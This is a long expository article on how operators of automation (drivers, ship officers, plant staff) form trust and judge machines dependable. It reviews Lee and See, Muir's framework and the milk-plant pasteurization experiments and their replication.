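# How operators come to judge automation dependable through experience

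## Who are the operators, and what do trust, reliance and reliability mean?

An operator is a person who supervises an automated system and can intervene or take over. Automation is technology that carries out, wholly or partly, a function that a person would otherwise perform, such as steering a car or holding a boiler at a steady temperature. Pilots, ships' officers and process-plant staff have worked as operators for decades, and drivers have done so more recently. Most operators understand the machine only in part. They begin with expectations about particular things it does, and after enough time with it they may form a broader view of whether they can depend on it. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have studied this judgement mostly as trust, an idea they borrowed from research on relationships between people.

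Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defined it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that such jobs oddly combine a great deal of responsibility with very little to do. According to Bainbridge (1983), the operator still has to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilize the process, and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill.

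A driver on a motorway has switched on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Together these functions make up Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles* that at this level the human is formally still driving, bears complete responsibility and must supervise the car constantly. The car approaches a bend where the lane markings have faded. The driver can leave the steering to the car and look at the navigation screen, leave the steering to the car but watch the road with her hands close to the wheel, or steer herself. She faces the same choice again a few hundred metres further on.

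The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) uses the term "automation usage decision" for the choice between relying on automation and working by hand. Watching is a middle course that also gives the operator a good basis for choosing between the two. A driver who does not look at the road, for example, lacks that basis. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the supervisor to someone working through a talented assistant, who must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs any human skill.

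### Trust, reliance and reliability

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation much as it does their relationships with each other. The most widely used definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help achieve one's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter because a driver who could foresee every steering correction would not need to trust the car, and neither would a driver who had nothing to lose if it drifted.

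Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of risk that results from depending on someone. Lee and See organise these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver believes that lane centring has coped with faded markings before, so she feels assured about the bend, intends to leave the function on, and does so. In this account, trust is the attitude, and it has an emotional side as well as a reasoned one.

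Reliance is the last step, the act of leaving the task to the automation. It is often a matter of degree, since a system may have many modes, but most experiments treat it as on or off. Reliability is a property of the machine, the measured rate at which it performs correctly under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a success rate measured on dry motorways is a poor guide to how the same car will perform in snow.

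Trust, an attitude, needs to be kept separate from reliance, an act, because a researcher who defines trust as reliance cannot distinguish it from the other causes of reliance. A driver may trust her cruise control completely and still not switch it on, because her exit is half a minute away and it is not worth the effort. Another driver may dislike the way her car wanders in its lane but leave lane centring on while she deals with a crying child, because she has too much to do.

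Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in themselves, so it can differ from trust. In Lee and Moray's experiments with simulated process control, reviewed by Lee and See, operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automatic controller was low, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. Someone with modest trust in a machine may therefore hand over the task because she trusts herself even less. Similarly, in a study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one, who had less confidence in their own route-finding.

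Trust also does not always match reliability. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, the automation reproduced the participants' behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did, but they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

Workload affects how well people watch automation. When people had several other tasks and the automation was highly reliable, they missed many of its failures, but they caught almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults showed the same pattern. One explanation is that people trust the automation too much and so watch it less, which keeps them from noticing failures that would lower their trust. But Lee and See report Neville Moray's argument that such operators may be monitoring in a nearly optimal way, balancing the attention it takes to look against the small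 chance of a failure. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of overtrust unless we also know what else the operator had to attend to.

### How well trust fits the machine

Lee and See describe how well trust matches capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. The following examples use invented numbers and simplify trust, which is an attitude, to the success rate an operator expects from the system.

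Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Suppose lane centring handles 90 of every 100 bends on a road without help. A driver who expects it to handle 90 has calibrated trust. One who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 distrusts it.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Suppose a driver uses three cars whose lane centring succeeds in 60, 80 and 97 of 100 bends, and she expects 77, 79 and 81. The best and worst cars differ by 37 points, but she expects a difference of only 4. Her average expectation matches the true average of 79, so a researcher who compared only averages would call her perfectly calibrated. Yet she overtrusts the worst car by 17 points and distrusts the best by 16.

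Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function, situation or time rather than to the system as a whole. If distance-keeping succeeds in 98 of 100 situations and lane centring in 80, a driver with high functional specificity expects those two rates, while a driver with low functional specificity may expect 89 from the car as a whole. Temporal specificity works similarly. If lane centring handles 95 of 100 bends in dry weather and 65 in heavy rain, and one bend in six comes in heavy rain, its long-run rate is 90. A driver who expects 90 in all weather underestimates it by 5 points when it is dry and overestimates it by 25 in heavy rain.

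Operators' trust can have high functional specificity, meaning that they trust some parts of a system more than others. In simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and See add that how specific trust is depends on operators' goals and the information they receive, so the result may not apply to a car whose functions share one switch and one dashboard symbol. A single judgment of a whole machine necessarily has low functional specificity, which is one reason researchers distinguish the perceived predictability of particular acts from dependability, a lasting quality the operator attributes to the machine, and from faith about situations not yet met.

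The terms misuse and disuse describe behaviour. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much, which can result in monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The crew's behaviour shows that they relied on the navigation system too much, but we can only infer that they did so because they trusted it.

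According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which often occur because the designers did not consider how rare the fault is. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the time it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of 100 real faults and goes off wrongly in only 1 of 100 normal checks. If one check in a thousand has a fault, 100,000 checks will produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms has good reason to distrust them, but she will also be ignoring the warnings for nearly every real fault.

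Overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but misuse and disuse can also have other causes. The overloaded driver with the crying child may know exactly how poor her lane centring is and misuse it anyway. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists a cause of wrong choices that has nothing to do with trust, which is that operators may not realize that both the automated and the manual option are open to them. Walker and colleagues argue that overtrust is the serious safety problem at the lower SAE levels, where the driver must catch the errors. At Levels 4 and 5, where the passenger need not take control, they argue that the likelier and less serious problem is that people decline to use a capable system.

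### Trust before first use and trust learned in use

Operators usually have an opinion of a machine before they first use it. Many studies classify the sources of operators' trust using a scheme that Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015, which Kraus et al. (2019) summarize in *The more you know*. Dispositional trust is a personality trait, the person's general tendency to trust automation. Initial learned trust is an evaluation of the particular system based on knowledge gained before using it. Dynamic learned trust comes from the sum of experiences with the system during use. Situational trust depends on the context and the operator's current state, for instance when driving on a wet road at the end of a long day.

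People who are disposed to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The researchers had not expected this. Lee and See suggest a possible explanation for further study, which is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

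Reputation influences people who have no direct experience, and sometimes counteracts the experience people do have. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. Instruction, the third source, includes manuals, tutorials and, less helpfully, marketing.

Walker and colleagues use a study by Beggiato and colleagues to illustrate the change from one kind of trust to the other. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual, which gave them their initial learned trust. They then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Since the route was always the same, their trust had stabilised only within a limited set of situations.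 Walker and colleagues insist that experience should be measured by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, not by the kilometres covered.

It is less clear how long the earlier sources matter. Predisposition seems to matter most when the situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship develops. But it can also affect whether the operator gets any evidence of how the automation performs. Lee and See point out that a slightly more trusting operator may switch on an automatic pump controller, see it work and trust it more, while a slightly warier colleague stays with manual control and doesn't see how the controller performs. A small initial difference in trust can then grow.

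Kraus et al. noted in 2019 that Hoff and Bashir's scheme had not yet been empirically validated. *More Than a Feeling* provided some support in 2021. In its experiment with an unfamiliar robot, people's propensity to trust automation influenced their initial learned trust, which in turn influenced their dynamic learned trust. Walker and colleagues object that the line between situational and learned trust is blurred, so researchers use the terms interchangeably. They prefer a simpler division into expectations, which exist before use, and calibration, which covers everything that comes from it. That boundary at first use is the firmest part of the scheme and matters most for a judgement formed through experience.

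### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by having participants fill in a questionnaire or answer a single question about how much they trust the system, ideally several times, because trust changes during use. They also record behaviour, such as how often a driver checks the road or takes the wheel, and sometimes bodily signals such as skin conductance. Ratings and behaviour can agree well, as when Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored the automation. But behaviour is also affected by everything else that influences reliance. Walker and colleagues argue that many measures of trust lack objectivity, reliability or validity, and would accept a one-question rating only where there is no alternative.

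Even a very good rating cannot show calibration by itself. Suppose two drivers both rate their trust at 8 out of 10, but one's car handles 95 of 100 bends and the other's handles 60. The two drivers cannot be equally well calibrated. A researcher could see the difference between the cars in a log of their performance, but still could not tell which driver is right, because nobody has fixed what success rate an "8" stands for. It is easier to test whether ratings rise and fall with capability, which is closer to resolution.

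Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not help either, because an overtrusting user could give the same answers as a well-calibrated one. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 users of AI systems in South Korea and found that those who trusted their system more also believed more strongly that their trust matched its performance (a standardized coefficient of 0.631). The survey did not measure the performance of any system, so Rehman treats the answers as perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration.

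Walker and colleagues argue that assessing the balance between trust and capability offers more insight into how, why and when people use automation than measuring it objectively. They may be right about those questions. But their example of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take over when she expects the car to request it. To call that good calibration, an observer must know whether the car was near its limits.

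## What separates a judgement of dependability from trust in single behaviours?

A driver who has taken a bend forty times and felt the steering hold each time can expect her car to follow it again without having any opinion of the car as a whole. If she calls the car dependable, she credits it with a lasting quality that explains why the steering held all forty times and that will also show on bends she has never driven. Researchers took this distinction from studies of couples. Most people make it in everyday life when they separate what a partner did last week from what kind of person the partner is.

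### Acts and character in couples

Until the mid-1980s, psychologists mostly treated trust as a person's general disposition towards others. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel recalls that he, John Holmes and Mark Zanna argued against this view. They held that the trust that emerges between two people is specific to that pair, however trusting each is by temperament.

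Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust Scale*, divided trust in a partner into three parts. Predictability is the consistency of the partner's specific behaviours, judged from past experience. Dependability concerns the qualities of the partner as a person that justify confidence when there is a risk of getting hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will remain caring and responsive in an uncertain future.

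Their questionnaire has 17 statements, which people rate from −3 to 3. One of the five predictability items is that the partner behaves very consistently. One dependability item is that the respondent is certain the partner would not cheat, even with an opportunity and no chance of being caught. A faith item concerns important decisions in situations the couple have never faced before. Respondents could answer the consistency item from a careful record of the partner's behaviour. Such a record could hardly settle the cheating item, because few respondents have seen what their partner does when tempted and sure of not being caught, so they have to rely on their opinion of the partner's character.

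That item also shows why risk matters to the theory. In Holmes's later version, as restated by Campbell and Camanto (2025) in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, new partners' trust is largely hope because they have little shared history. As their lives become more entangled, each has more to lose and their interests conflict in more situations. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) call such situations interdependence dilemmas and ask why only some partners forgo their immediate self-interest in them.

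A dilemma of this kind is informative because caring and selfish people behave alike when kindness requires no sacrifice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caring partner gives someone a lift 95% of the time when it is on the way, and a selfish partner does so 90% of the time. When the lift takes a whole evening, the caring partner gives it 80% of the time and the selfish one 20%. Someone who starts out thinking both kinds of partner equally likely should raise her probability of having a caring one from 50% to 51% after one lift that was on the way, and to about 63% after ten. A single lift that took a whole evening should raise it from 50% to 80%.

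The 1985 study is weak evidence that people hold three separate judgements. Rempel now calls it seriously under-powered by today's standards and its results preliminary. *Trust in close relationships*, the paper that introduced the scale, also reported that all three forms of trust were strongly related among women. Campbell and Camanto describe better support from their own recent research, which confirmed the three factors and a general factor shared by the items. The structure was the same among 387 people in relationships of less than six months and 460 in relationships of more than five years. But trust was as high in the new relationships as in the old ones, so a high dependability rating does not prove that the rater has much evidence for it.

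An experiment published by Holmes and Rempel in 1989 suggests that opinions of a person's acts and opinions of the person can move in opposite directions. Of 82 established couples, a third recalled a time when the partner was responsive to their needs, a third recalled a disappointment, and a control group recalled neither. The couples then discussed a difficult issue, and each partner watched a recording and rated the moments that had affected them. Among couples with medium trust, those who had recalled the happy memory rated their partner's behaviour more positively than the control group did, but rated the motives behind it more negatively. With three levels of trust and three conditions, there were only about nine couples in each cell, so the result needs a larger test. It is at least consistent with a two-year study that Miller and Rempel published in 2004. In that study, people's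 willingness to credit the partner with good motives, even when they felt the partner had behaved badly, predicted whether trust rose or fell more than how the conflicts turned out.

### Muir's table

The human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir applied this account to machines in 1987 and 1994. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) reproduces her table and definitions. Muir defines predictability as the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability is how far operators can rely on the capability of the entire machine, rather than specific components. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations, beyond the evidence of its behaviour so far.

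These definitions describe how far an expectation extends, but not what the operator expects. Muir took that from Bernard Barber, who in 1983 had distinguished three expectations in social life. Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. Technical competence is the expectation that others can perform their roles well, as a patient expects of a surgeon. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that others will meet their duty to put someone else's interests before their own. A navigation system that navigated perfectly but sent drivers past a paying sponsor's petrol stations would show technical competence but not fiduciary responsibility.

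Muir made a table that crosses Barber's expectations, as rows, with the three parts of trust in couples, as columns. It has five rows because she split persistence into physical, biological and moral kinds. The technical competence row comes closest to what most operators want to know. In its statements, *j* stands for the trusted person or thing.

The entry for predictability is "j's behaviour is predictable", which concerns individual behaviours. An operator in a chemical plant, for example, might expect the pump to speed up whenever the level in a tank drops. Consistency alone is not enough for trust, since a controller that always overshoots by 5% is perfectly predictable. The operator can work around the overshoot, but she will not think better of the controller for being consistent. The couples' scale avoids this difficulty because several of its predictability items are about unpleasant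 surprises, such as a partner doing something embarrassing. Rempel now uses "distrust" for a confident expectation of a bad outcome.

The entry for dependability, "j has a dependable nature", has j as its subject rather than j's behaviour. An operator who accepts it has an opinion of the controller that doesn't mention tanks or levels, and she could tell it to a colleague in one sentence.

Muir wrote under faith that j "will continue to be dependable in the future". The column heading mentions motives, but this entry only projects j's dependable nature into the future. Her definition of faith goes further, because it includes situations for which the operator has no behavioural evidence. An operator could believe that the controller will keep working as it does now in the conditions she knows, and still not know how it would behave in a power cut.

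Motives matter more in the row for fiduciary responsibility, which describes j, the trusted party, as consistently responsible, responsible by nature and responsible in the future. Muir and Neville Moray expected fiduciary responsibility to fit machines less well than competence. In their 1996 experiment with a simulated milk plant, competence did best capture what operators meant by trust.

### From repeated acts to a lasting quality

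An operator moves from the left of Muir's table to the right by inference, in three steps. She first sees the machine do the same thing many times in similar conditions and comes to expect it. She then attributes this regularity to a stable quality of the machine. Finally, she uses that quality to predict what the machine will do in a case she has not tried.

An operator judges a machine dependable when she attributes its successes to a quality of the machine, but there are other possible explanations. The conditions may have been so easy that any machine would have succeeded. The operator may have been lucky, or her own small corrections may have prevented failures without her noticing. Even if a quality of the machine was responsible, it may be narrower than she thinks. A controller can be very good at holding a level steady because its designers tuned it for that, yet not be especially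 good at restarting after a shutdown.

One example, again with invented numbers, is a ship's officer who supervises an autopilot. Over a year she has seen it hold the planned track on 200 of 200 occasions in calm open water, 98 of 100 in a crosswind, 57 of 60 at planned turns, 38 of 40 after another ship's wake, and 12 of 20 in strong cross-currents off harbour mouths. At first she has a separate expectation for each situation. After some months she stops thinking about them separately, and when a new colleague asks about the autopilot, she says it is dependable. Her answer sounds fair given the autopilot's total record of 405 successes in 420.

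The single judgement saves her work because she no longer has to notice which condition the ship is in before she knows how closely to watch. She can keep to a steady routine, perhaps looking at the track every fifteen minutes instead of every five, which frees eight glances an hour for traffic and weather. The judgement also covers new cases. The first time the ship meets a following sea, with large waves overtaking it from behind, none of her five expectations applies, but she leaves the autopilot on because she considers it dependable.

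The general judgement loses specificity. Her overall record implies that the autopilot fails on one occasion in 28, but in cross-currents it fails on two in five. If she relies on the general judgement off a harbour mouth, she will watch too little where the autopilot is worst and the rocks are closest. The total also overstates the autopilot's dependability, because nearly half of it comes from calm water, where a poor autopilot would probably have done just as well. Her confidence about the following sea is justified only as far as that sea resembles the conditions on her list. If overtaking waves push the ship about much as a cross-current does, her best estimate of the autopilot's success rate is nearer 60% than 96%.

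She can combine the list and the single judgement by treating the automation as "dependable, except in cross-currents". This is almost as simple as the single judgement and includes the most important detail from the list. But she must know the exception and remember it when it matters, and the general judgement makes both harder by giving her less reason to check how the automation behaves.

### Two other schemes

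Shoshana Zuboff found a similar progression in her 1988 field studies of workers adapting to computerized manufacturing. As Lee and See summarize it, trust in the new technology depended first on trial-and-error experience, then on understanding how it operated, and finally on a leap of faith. Lee and See's scheme, which builds on work by John Lee and Moray in 1992, sorts the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

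| Scheme | Closest to single acts | Middle | Furthest from single acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rempel and colleagues; Muir | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Lee and See | Performance | Process | Purpose |

The table's rows do not match exactly. In the middle column, Muir's entry is an opinion about the machine's nature, while Zuboff's is knowledge of how it works. Many drivers think their cars are dependable but could not explain how lane centring finds the lane, and an engineer may understand a controller thoroughly and conclude that nobody should depend on it. Lee and See include both ideas under process, which they describe as trust in the agent rather than in its specific actions. That description is very close to Muir's dependability, but they also say that operators tend to trust algorithms they can understand.

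Researchers also disagree about when understanding develops as trust forms. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, describe three-stage definitions of trust in automation that begin with an accurate mental model that lets the operator both understand and predict the system. On that reading, understanding comes with prediction in the first stage, whereas Zuboff places it after a period of trial and error.

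Lee and See also place Barber's expectations differently from Muir. Muir treats competence as a row, so an operator can expect competent acts, a competent nature and competence in future. Lee and See put competence under performance, persistence under process and fiduciary responsibility under purpose. Their scheme is simpler, but it no longer separates what the operator expects from how far the expectation goes beyond the evidence. Muir's version is more useful for the officer with the autopilot, because all the officer's expectations concern competence and differ only in how far they go beyond the evidence.

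Lee and See add a point missing from Muir's columns, that operators can reason in both directions. Operators can infer the underlying process from a machine's performance, and the designers' intent from the process. If they know the designers' intent, they can also infer the process from it and estimate performance before seeing the machine do anything. Operators can therefore judge the whole machine before they experience its acts, which is one reason to test whether trust develops in the order that Muir proposed. Lee and See also expect trust to suffer when these levels conflict, as when a machine advertised for heavy weather performs badly in light rain.

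### Can a machine have dispositions or motives?

A pump can have a nature, because a disposition does not require a mind. Glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, because its structure would make it break if someone dropped it. In the same sense, an autopilot's sensors and software are a lasting cause of how it would behave in a following sea, whether or not it ever meets one. Muir's middle column may suit a machine better than a person in this respect, since engineers can open the machine up and examine what produces its behaviour. The operator seldom can, and an update may replace the software without changing anything she can see. Her evidence about the machine's nature then comes from the old software.

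Motives are harder to apply to machines, so Lee and See replace the machine's motive with the designer's intent. If someone has told the operator what the automation was designed to do, she will tend to trust it to do that. This gives her faith in the automation a basis, but a weak guarantee, because the designer's good intentions cannot help an autopilot in a current the designer never considered, whereas a caring partner who notices a problem will usually try to fix it.

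Rempel argues that if the core of trust is the certainty someone attaches to an expectation, people can trust practically anything, including computers, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. But this argument extends only the definition of trust to machines. In his own research on couples, changes in trust followed the motives that people saw behind each other's conduct. If those perceived motives drive trust between partners, findings about how that trust grows and recovers may not hold for an operator who sees no motive behind a machine's behaviour.

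The argument about risk needs the most revision when applied to machines. In a couple, the situations in which one partner could be badly hurt are often those in which the other has to give something up to help, so the same events are both dangerous and informative. A machine gives up nothing when it performs well. Difficult conditions distinguish a good autopilot from a poor one, and they need not be dangerous. An autopilot can easily hold a straight course past a reef in calm weather, even though the passage is dangerous for the ship. It is harder for it to hold a course in confused currents far from land, where the ship is in almost no danger. An officer who judges the autopilot as she would a person may become too confident after passing the reef and pay little attention to how it handles the open-sea currents, which would be more informative. Difficult but harmless conditions are also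 good for deliberately testing the autopilot.

### Does experience justify the judgement?

A sceptic could accept this description of operators and still object that their experience doesn't justify judging the automation dependable. Experience justifies prediction only in familiar situations. If the officer has used the autopilot only in calm and moderate seas, she can predict its behaviour only in those conditions, and calling it dependable adds nothing but confidence. Conditions, equipment and tasks also keep changing, so she can never consider the question of whether to trust it settled.

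Muir has a reply to the first part of this objection, since she defines faith as going beyond the behavioural evidence and doesn't claim that the evidence proves it. Her scheme describes what operators expect, and an officer who meets a following sea at night has to form some expectation of how the autopilot will behave. The sceptic's principle is also too strict. No two nights at sea are identical, so if experience justified prediction only in identical conditions, it would never justify any. A difference between the old and new situations matters only if it affects the autopilot, as a change in wave direction may and the colour of an approaching ship does not. An operator with Zuboff's kind of understanding has some idea which differences matter, so she is better off than one who has only a long record of successes.

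The reply works less well for dependability than for faith. Operators regard a machine's dependability as something they have learned from its behaviour, but their judgement covers the whole machine, including functions they have seldom or never watched. They therefore go beyond the evidence when they judge the machine dependable, which is earlier than Muir's definition of faith suggests. This step is easier to miss than the one in faith because the judgement feels like a summary of experience.

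Muir's account does not require the judgement of dependability to be final. Her columns stand for different levels of experience, and an operator who attributes a lasting quality to a machine today can withdraw that judgement next month. Rempel describes the same thing in couples, where repeated disappointments that a partner once explained away can eventually lead that partner to reinterpret past events as well.

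*Trusting Automation* takes the emphasis on process further, arguing that the goal should be to support a continuing process of trusting, in which people and automation influence each other, rather than to maximize or even calibrate trust. This changes little for an autopilot that only follows a planned track, since the officer still needs to know how well it does so. It matters more for automation that adapts to the person using it. How such a system has behaved depends partly on how the operator has used it, so her opinion of it may be a poor guide for the colleague who takes the next watch.

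## Does trust in fact move from single behaviours to dependability?

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had assumed that couples first trust each other's predictable conduct, then each other's character, and finally rely on faith. Muir expected operators' trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in the same order, which her table shows from left to right. She and Neville Moray tested this on a simulated milk plant in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), but their operators' trust seemed to develop in the opposite order. A group in Japan and the United States later rebuilt the simulated plant and found neither order.

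### The milk plant

The plant pasteurizes raw milk. According to Jieun Lee's 2020 thesis, which used a rebuilt version of the simulation, raw milk collects in a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius passes into the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again. The operator tries to pasteurize as much of the milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which shuts the plant down.

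The operator always runs the heater by hand, adjusting the flow and temperature of the steam. The pump has a manual mode, in which the operator types in a target rate, and an automatic mode, in which the controller matches the rate to the milk flowing into the plant. Operators can switch between the two, so the share of time they spend in automatic mode is a measure of their reliance.

Muir and Moray built faults into the pump's control and its display. In Lee's version, when an operator asks for 20 litres a second, a pump with no control error delivers exactly 20. A pump with a constant control error always delivers 10% too much, or 22 litres. A pump with a variable control error delivers a random amount centred on 20, which falls between 19.6 and 20.4 about two-thirds of the time. The display can likewise be accurate, read 10% too high or fluctuate at random. Three kinds of control and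 three kinds of display make nine plants. In the plant with both constant errors, an operator who asks for 20 litres gets 22 and sees 24.2 on the display.

Comparing the two kinds of error separates the effects of predictability and accuracy. An operator who notices the constant error can ask for 18.2 litres to get 20. A pump with a variable error is right on average, but operators can't correct the error because it is unpredictable. According to Lee's summary of the 1996 results, operators trusted the exact pump most, the pump with the constant error less and the pump with the variable error least. Errors in the display had the same effect. Operators who encountered a constant error lost some trust but regained it once they had worked out how the error behaved.

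After each run, the operators marked their answers on 100-millimetre lines running from "not at all" to "extremely high". For predictability, they rated to what extent they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment. For dependability, they rated how much they could count on the pump to do its job, and for faith, how well it would cope with other states of the system in the future. They rated their overall trust in the pump separately.

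Muir and Moray then used regression to find which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust. Each operator gave one rating of each kind at each stage, so faith predicts trust well at a stage if the operators who give higher faith ratings also trust the pump more. The usual measure is R-squared, the proportion of the variation in trust between operators that a rating accounts for. Stepwise regression picks the best single predictor and adds another only if it improves the prediction enough. Muir and Moray ran the regression for the first training session, the last training session and the final run on the plant with exact control and an accurate display.

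### The reversed order

The best predictor of trust was faith at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, an early paper about the rebuilt plant, calls this the opposite of what Muir and Moray had predicted.

The result is understandable, because a beginner has no record to go on, so any trust she has must go beyond the evidence, as faith does in Muir's scheme. Lee and See's point that operators can reason from a designer's intent to a machine's performance also gives us reason to expect it. On this reading, an operator starts with a general opinion of the pump and gradually replaces it with knowledge of what the pump does. Her trust would become more specific with experience, not more general as Muir hypothesised.

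*Trust in automation. Part II* also reports that operators' trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. Lee's account of the original suggests what some of them were, since trust grew over repeated runs when the pump had no error or a constant one, but not when it had a variable one. If the level of trust mostly stayed the same, the shift from faith to predictability was a change in which ratings correlated with trust among the operators at three moments, rather than a growth in trust.

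Muir and Moray's experiment gives better evidence about whether operators move from judging single acts to judging a lasting quality. The experimenters introduced the faults themselves, so it is clear what lowered trust, whereas a regression on ratings cannot establish the cause. When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same system, or to other systems. This is what one would expect if operators blame a fault on something about the component and then use that opinion to judge its other functions, even those that have worked properly.

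The finding concerns distrust, and does not show that good performance in one function raises trust in another to the same degree. The distrust also did not spread beyond the component, so the operators may have judged the pump and its neighbouring components as separate machines.

Any sign of incompetence in the pump reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's performance. An operator who cared only about output would have ignored such a sign, so this result also fits the idea that operators try to infer an underlying quality from the pump's individual behaviours. Operators who trusted the automation used it, and those who distrusted it preferred to run the pump by hand.

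### The rebuilt plant

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. According to Lee's thesis, twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions, and 9.7 on average, until they scored 80%. They then ran each of the nine plants four times. Three lost control of the main vat and crashed the plant, leaving nine students for the analysis. Lee used the three points from the original experiment and added a fourth, immediately after the operators first tried the automatic pump.

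| When the nine operators gave their ratings | R-squared, predictability | R-squared, dependability | R-squared, faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | .42 | .90 | .45 |
| First training session | .83 | .92 | .69 |
| Last training session | .42 | .86 | .26 |
| Plant with exact control and honest display | .69 | .90 | .52 |

Dependability leads in every row, and by a wide margin in the first and third. The result in the second row is less secure than it looks, because ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped too much there for the regression to separate them properly. Lee therefore also ran the regression with each left out in turn. Predictability and faith together then accounted for .84 of the differences in trust, and dependability alone for .80. The thesis thus reports both .92 and .80 for what seems to be the same relationship, and on the .80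 figure dependability has no lead over the other two combined.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 paper as a failed replication. That is fair for the order of the predictors, but some of the other results partly replicated. Operators rated their trust in the pump at an average of 83 out of 100 when its display was accurate and 75 when the display fluctuated. Their trust in the exact pump rose from 78 on the first run to 82 on the fourth. The correlation between trust and use of the automatic mode was .31.

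Errors in the pump's control, which had lowered trust in 1996, did not reliably do so in Tsukuba. The constant control error lowered the operators' scores to 91%, compared with 95% for the variable error, but trust did not fall to match. Scores were lower because the constant error, at 2 litres a second, was about six times the average size of the variable one. Trust stayed up because, according to the interviews, nine of the twelve students noticed that something was wrong but could not tell errors in the control from errors in the display. The rebuilt pump also ran at 20 litres a second by default, while a picture of the original plant showed 80, so faults of the same percentage may have been harder to see. The rebuilt plant was therefore a weak test of whether predictability matters, because operators can hardly learn to predict an error they have not identified.

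The two studies also differ on which expectation best explained trust. It was competence in the 1996 study and responsibility in eight of the nine plants in the Tsukuba study. This difference is less important than it sounds, because the two questions were similar. For competence, participants judged whether the pump performed its function properly, and for responsibility, whether it performed the task it was designed to do. Their answers to the two questions correlated at between .64 and .97 across the nine plants.

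### Engineers, Americans and drivers

Muir and Moray's operators were engineering students, but only some of Lee's were, so Lee ran the plant again with twelve engineering undergraduates, six of them women. In this shorter version, the students trained until they scored 80% or had completed seven sessions (4.5 on average), and they ran each plant once. Two crashed the plant, leaving ten for the analysis of the nine plants. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust after the first use of the automatic pump, after the first training session and on the plant without errors. After the last training session, though, faith had an R-squared of .72 and dependability only .24.

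Lee looked into this exception by asking when each student felt they understood the machinery. Dependability predicted trust best when students said they understood the pump, and faith predicted it best when they said they understood the heater. Zuboff's factory workers had also made a leap of faith after understanding. But the students ran the heater entirely by hand, and it is hard to see why understanding it would give them faith in an automatic pump. With so few students, the exception may be due to chance.

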